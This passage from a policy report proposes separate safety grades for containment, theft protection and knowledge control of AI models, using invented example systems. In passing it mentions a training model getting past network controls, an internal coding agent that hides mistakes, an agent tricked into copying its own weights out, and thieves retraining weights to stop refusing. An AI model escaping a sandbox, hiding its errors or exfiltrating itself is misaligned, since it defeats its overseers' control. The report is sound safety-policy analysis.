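The categories mix subjects with paths to harm. CBRN is a subject, and OpenAI's definition of it covers both attacks and accidents. Loss of control is a path that could lead to harm in any subject. An agent that broke into a hospital's network by mistake could count under cyber offence or loss of control. To decide whether to fix its sandbox or its user checks, a company would still have to work out which path the harm had taken.

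### A grid with three scales

The following grid is this report's own illustration, and no developer or regulator uses it. It has separate scales for containment, theft protection and knowledge control. Knowledge control covers users who misuse a model. For simplicity, that includes users who order an agent to do harm, although such orders may involve little new knowledge.

To choose a grade, a developer imagines that all the safeguards on one scale have failed and estimates the worst harm that could realistically follow. The borders come from the two OpenAI documents, which define serious harm differently:

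- **Grade 1:** the harm would stay below the border for grade 2.
- **Grade 2:** the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.
- **Grade 3:** the model could contribute to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The grade then determines the safeguards, and each grade adds to the one below:

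| Grade | Containment | Theft protection | Knowledge control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer limits the model's permissions to its task and logs its actions | Encryption, individual logins and access records | Usage rules and refusal training |
| 2 | A sandbox restricts internet access, software monitors what the model does, and people approve risky steps | Few people can reach the weights, two must approve any transfer, and hired attackers test the defences | Classifiers, account monitoring, identity checks for sensitive work, and tests by experts |
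| 3 | Training runs have no live internet, monitors cover every run, staff can stop a run within minutes, and work continues only after a written safety case | Defences that should hold against a hostile government and against staff with legitimate access | Only vetted users get help with the most dangerous subjects, outsiders test the safeguards repeatedly, and the developer removes hazardous training data where it can |

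Most of the grade 3 containment measures already exist. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token (a word or part of a word) a model produces, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. After a model in training got past network controls in September, OpenAI built a "control room" that can stop further output within 35 seconds of a command.

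Theft protection is harder. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard aims at roughly grade 2, and nobody may yet be able to meet grade 3 in full. A grade therefore has to describe the protection a system needs, whether or not its developer can provide it. Publishing both the grade needed and the grade achieved would show any shortfall. If a model needed grade 3 and its developer could achieve only grade 2, the developer would have to delay the model, weaken it or explain why it went ahead.

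The borders between grades are crude because they ignore how likely the harm is. The grades therefore depend heavily on what counts as realistic, and experts still disagree about how much current models would help an attacker. But a common measure of harm is necessary to compare grades on different scales, such as "grade 2 containment" and "grade 2 theft protection".

### Three invented systems

Suppose a university group trains a model on genetic sequences and laboratory results to predict how viruses change, and plans to publish the weights. Tests show that the model could help an expert design a variant of a dangerous virus that evades existing immunity. The model only produces sequences and has no tools, so it needs grade 1 containment. But it needs grade 3 knowledge control because someone could use one of its designs to start a pandemic.

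If the group knew only that its model was at level 3, it might spend money on an elaborate sandbox for a model that cannot act. It might also plan to add safeguards after release, when it would be too late.

Another example is a general model that millions of people use through an interface. It can help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, so it needs grade 3 knowledge control. It can also run programs in an isolated workspace. The company estimates that if the model escaped, it could cause a few billion dollars of disruption before staff shut it down, which calls for grade 2 containment.

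Suppose the company's classifiers meet grade 3 but its security would stop only ordinary criminals. It could truthfully advertise "level 3 misuse safeguards", and customers might think the rating covers the whole system. A hostile government could bypass those safeguards by stealing the weights.

The last system is an agent that writes and tests code for a company's next models. Only employees use it, and the company lets it reach the internet, their messages, its code and some of its infrastructure, as OpenAI does with its own internal models. The agent works for days at a time and has sometimes hidden mistakes. It could build a lasting fault into later models that millions of people will use, so it needs grade 3 containment. An employee could also order it to attack another company, but it is only moderately good at hacking, so grade 2 knowledge control is enough.

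A safety level based on what the public can get from a model could miss this system, because it is not publicly deployed. Its developer might then prepare carefully for outside users, although there are none, and give the agent wide permissions.

| System | Containment | Knowledge control | Highest of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight biology model | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| General model behind an interface | 2 | 3 | 3 |
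| Agent used inside a company | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If each system got a single level, set by its highest grade, all of them would be at level 3, although the biology model hardly needs a sandbox and the internal agent needs the strictest one. A single biological scale would fail for anthrax and Lassa virus in the same way. The AI examples are invented, so they don't show how often real systems differ this much. But OpenAI already requires different combinations of safeguards for its three areas of ability, which suggests the differences are common enough to matter.

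### Why theft protection depends on the other grades

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers, account checks and monitoring, and can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. The thief can also run it as an agent with no sandbox or human oversight.

So theft protection should be at least as strict as the higher of the other two grades. If C is the containment grade, K the knowledge-control grade and T the theft-protection grade, the rule is:

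T ≥ max(C, K)

For the general model, C is 2 and K is 3, so T must be 3. The company with excellent classifiers and ordinary security breaks the rule, and it would gain more from better security than from better classifiers. If it then retrained the model without the dangerous biology and tests showed that K had fallen to 2, grade 2 security would be enough. If it later gave the model broad control of customers' computers and C rose to 3, it would need grade 3 security again, even though the model knew no more than before.

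While its weights stay private, the biology model needs T = 3 because of K. The university would have to protect a research project against a hostile government, which few universities could do. This is a good reason to remove the dangerous data early, or not to train the model.

The internal agent needs T = 3 because of C, but the rule may be too strict here. Part of the agent's danger comes from its access to the company's code and infrastructure, which someone who steals the weights does not get. If the company can show that a stolen copy would do at most grade 2 harm, grade 2 security is defensible. The argument would not work for a model like Astra. According to OpenAI, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A thief could supply the tools. It seems sensible to treat the rule as the default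 and make the developer justify any exception.

The rule sets a minimum for T, and some models need a higher T. A model might be useless to terrorists and safe to run but very good at AI research. A government that stole it could use it to build more dangerous models, so T might be 3 even if C and K were both 1. OpenAI's framework similarly requires only security safeguards for models that reach its High level of self-improvement capability.

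If no model needed more protection against theft than the minimum implied by its other two grades, developers would not need a third scale. The theft grade would still be worth publishing, because the grade a company achieves can fall below the grade it needs. Security cannot stop a rival from training an imitation on a hosted model's answers, so limits on each account's queries belong under knowledge control.

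### What open release does to the rule

Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody needs to steal them. The rule still requires strict theft protection, but it is void because no action could provide that protection. The dangers that made the rule strict remain. The biology model still needs grade 3 knowledge control, but the university can no longer provide it, and responsibility for containment passes to whoever downloads the model.

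The EU code reflects the first part of this by requiring developers who sign it to keep up their security measures until they publish a model's weights or securely delete them. It also exempts a model from those measures if people can already download a more capable one, much as the American AI Diffusion Rule would have done. That exemption makes sense only if the comparison covers the dangerous abilities. A general open-weight model may score higher overall than the university's model and still know much less about viruses.

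Before releasing a model's weights, the developer has to replace the rule with a different test. It would assume that every safeguard outside the weights is gone, retrain the model as an attacker might, and grade it again. If C and K are both 1, the developer can publish the weights. If either is 3, it should not, unless people can already download a model with the same dangerous ability. Grade 2 requires judgement, because open models also help researchers and defenders, and the grid does not measure benefits.

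OpenAI's framework includes parts of this test. It lists the release of weights as a change that can make earlier safety reports out of date, and it suggests fine-tuning a model during tests if the company intends to release the weights. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples.)

### Grading the training data

OpenAI lists data filtering as a possible safeguard, but developers need to know which data is dangerous before they can filter it. Some scientists have proposed classifying data by "biosecurity data levels", modelled on biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open to everyone. The strictest controls would apply to data that could teach a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, such as measurements of how particular mutations affect a virus's spread or its ability to evade immunity.

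In the influenza laboratory, for example, a list of common bird influenza sequences might be graded at the lowest level. A table showing how each of hundreds of H5N1 mutations affects airborne spread between ferrets would be near the top. Approved researchers might be allowed to study the table on a secure computer but not download it, and anyone who trained a model on it would have to test the model before sharing it.

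Data levels would also control knowledge, but one step earlier, and they would depend on security in the same way. A table dangerous enough to restrict should also be protected from theft. OpenAI's security programme already covers training data as well as weights.

The proposal has two main weaknesses. It works best for unpublished data, because copies of anything already online will survive. Also, as with the fuel deliveries in the American rules on secrecy, items that are harmless individually can be dangerous together, so grading each dataset alone could miss the hazard. Developers would still have to test the finished model. Even so, few laboratories can produce large sets of new measurements on dangerous viruses, so controls on those data would affect far fewer people than controls on models or users.

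### Objections to separate grades

Three scales with three grades each allow 27 combinations, and few people outside the field would learn what they all mean. The dependence rule reduces these to 14. When T is 1, C and K must both be 1, so there is only one combination. There are four combinations when T is 2 and nine when T is 3.

That is still a lot compared with a single level from 1 to 3, and there would be six boundaries to argue about instead of two. But developers already do much of the work. OpenAI, for example, has separate safeguards for users, misaligned models and security. Laboratories also use separate schemes for containment and select agents. The burden would be greatest for small academic groups, which might start with a short checklist and do a full assessment only if an answer suggested grade 2 or above.

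A more serious drawback is that the public would lose a simple signal. A journalist can report that a model has reached a new level, and a legislator can write that level into a bill, but "C2, T3, K3" is much harder to use. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has since proposed an even simpler approach, in which developers would set shared thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The company called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

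A model's perplexity could be a good trigger for grading it, because the number is hard to dispute and works for every developer's models if they all measure it the same way. It cannot replace the grades, because two models with equal perplexity could have been trained on very different biological data, and perplexity does not show who can access the weights.

Existing labels are also harder to compare across companies than they seem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds many shared features in companies' policies but notes that each policy is distinct, so "High" at OpenAI and "ASL-3" at Anthropic are not on the same scale. A company could keep most of the simplicity of a single label by publishing its highest grade as the headline and the three separate grades beneath it.

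Grading the risks separately could also lead to dividing the work among teams. If one team runs sandboxes, another guards the weights and a third handles misuse by users, no team may take responsibility for a danger that involves more than one of these risks. For example, a user might trick an agent into copying its own weights to an outside server. The misuse team could treat this as a jailbreak, the sandbox team as an escape and the security team as a theft, and each could wait for another to act.

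Someone therefore has to be responsible for all three grades and for the rule that connects them. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews all the safeguards. But it only makes recommendations, and the company's leadership can decide without it. Such arrangements can also change quickly. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. A single level would not prevent these gaps, because the same specialists would still do the work, but it might give one manager a clearer duty to coordinate their work.

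More grades could also give a company more chances to choose a favourable one. It might advertise excellent knowledge control and keep quiet about containment. It might also move a risk to the scale where it would get the best grade, for example by describing an agent's break-in as a security problem when the company's own sandbox was at fault.

If companies had to publish all three grades together, they could not advertise only the favorable ones. Separate grades might also give companies less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, since a higher containment grade would bring only stricter containment and, where the rules require it, better security.

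Neither point helps if the grade is wrong, so outsiders need to check the grades. A company can get a grade wrong in good faith. OpenAI was not running its new kind of monitoring on the model that attacked Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI has begun to allow some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi gives Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally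 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

In the same post, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. In the grid's terms, they will mostly check containment, so OpenAI's theft protection and knowledge control would need separate assessments.
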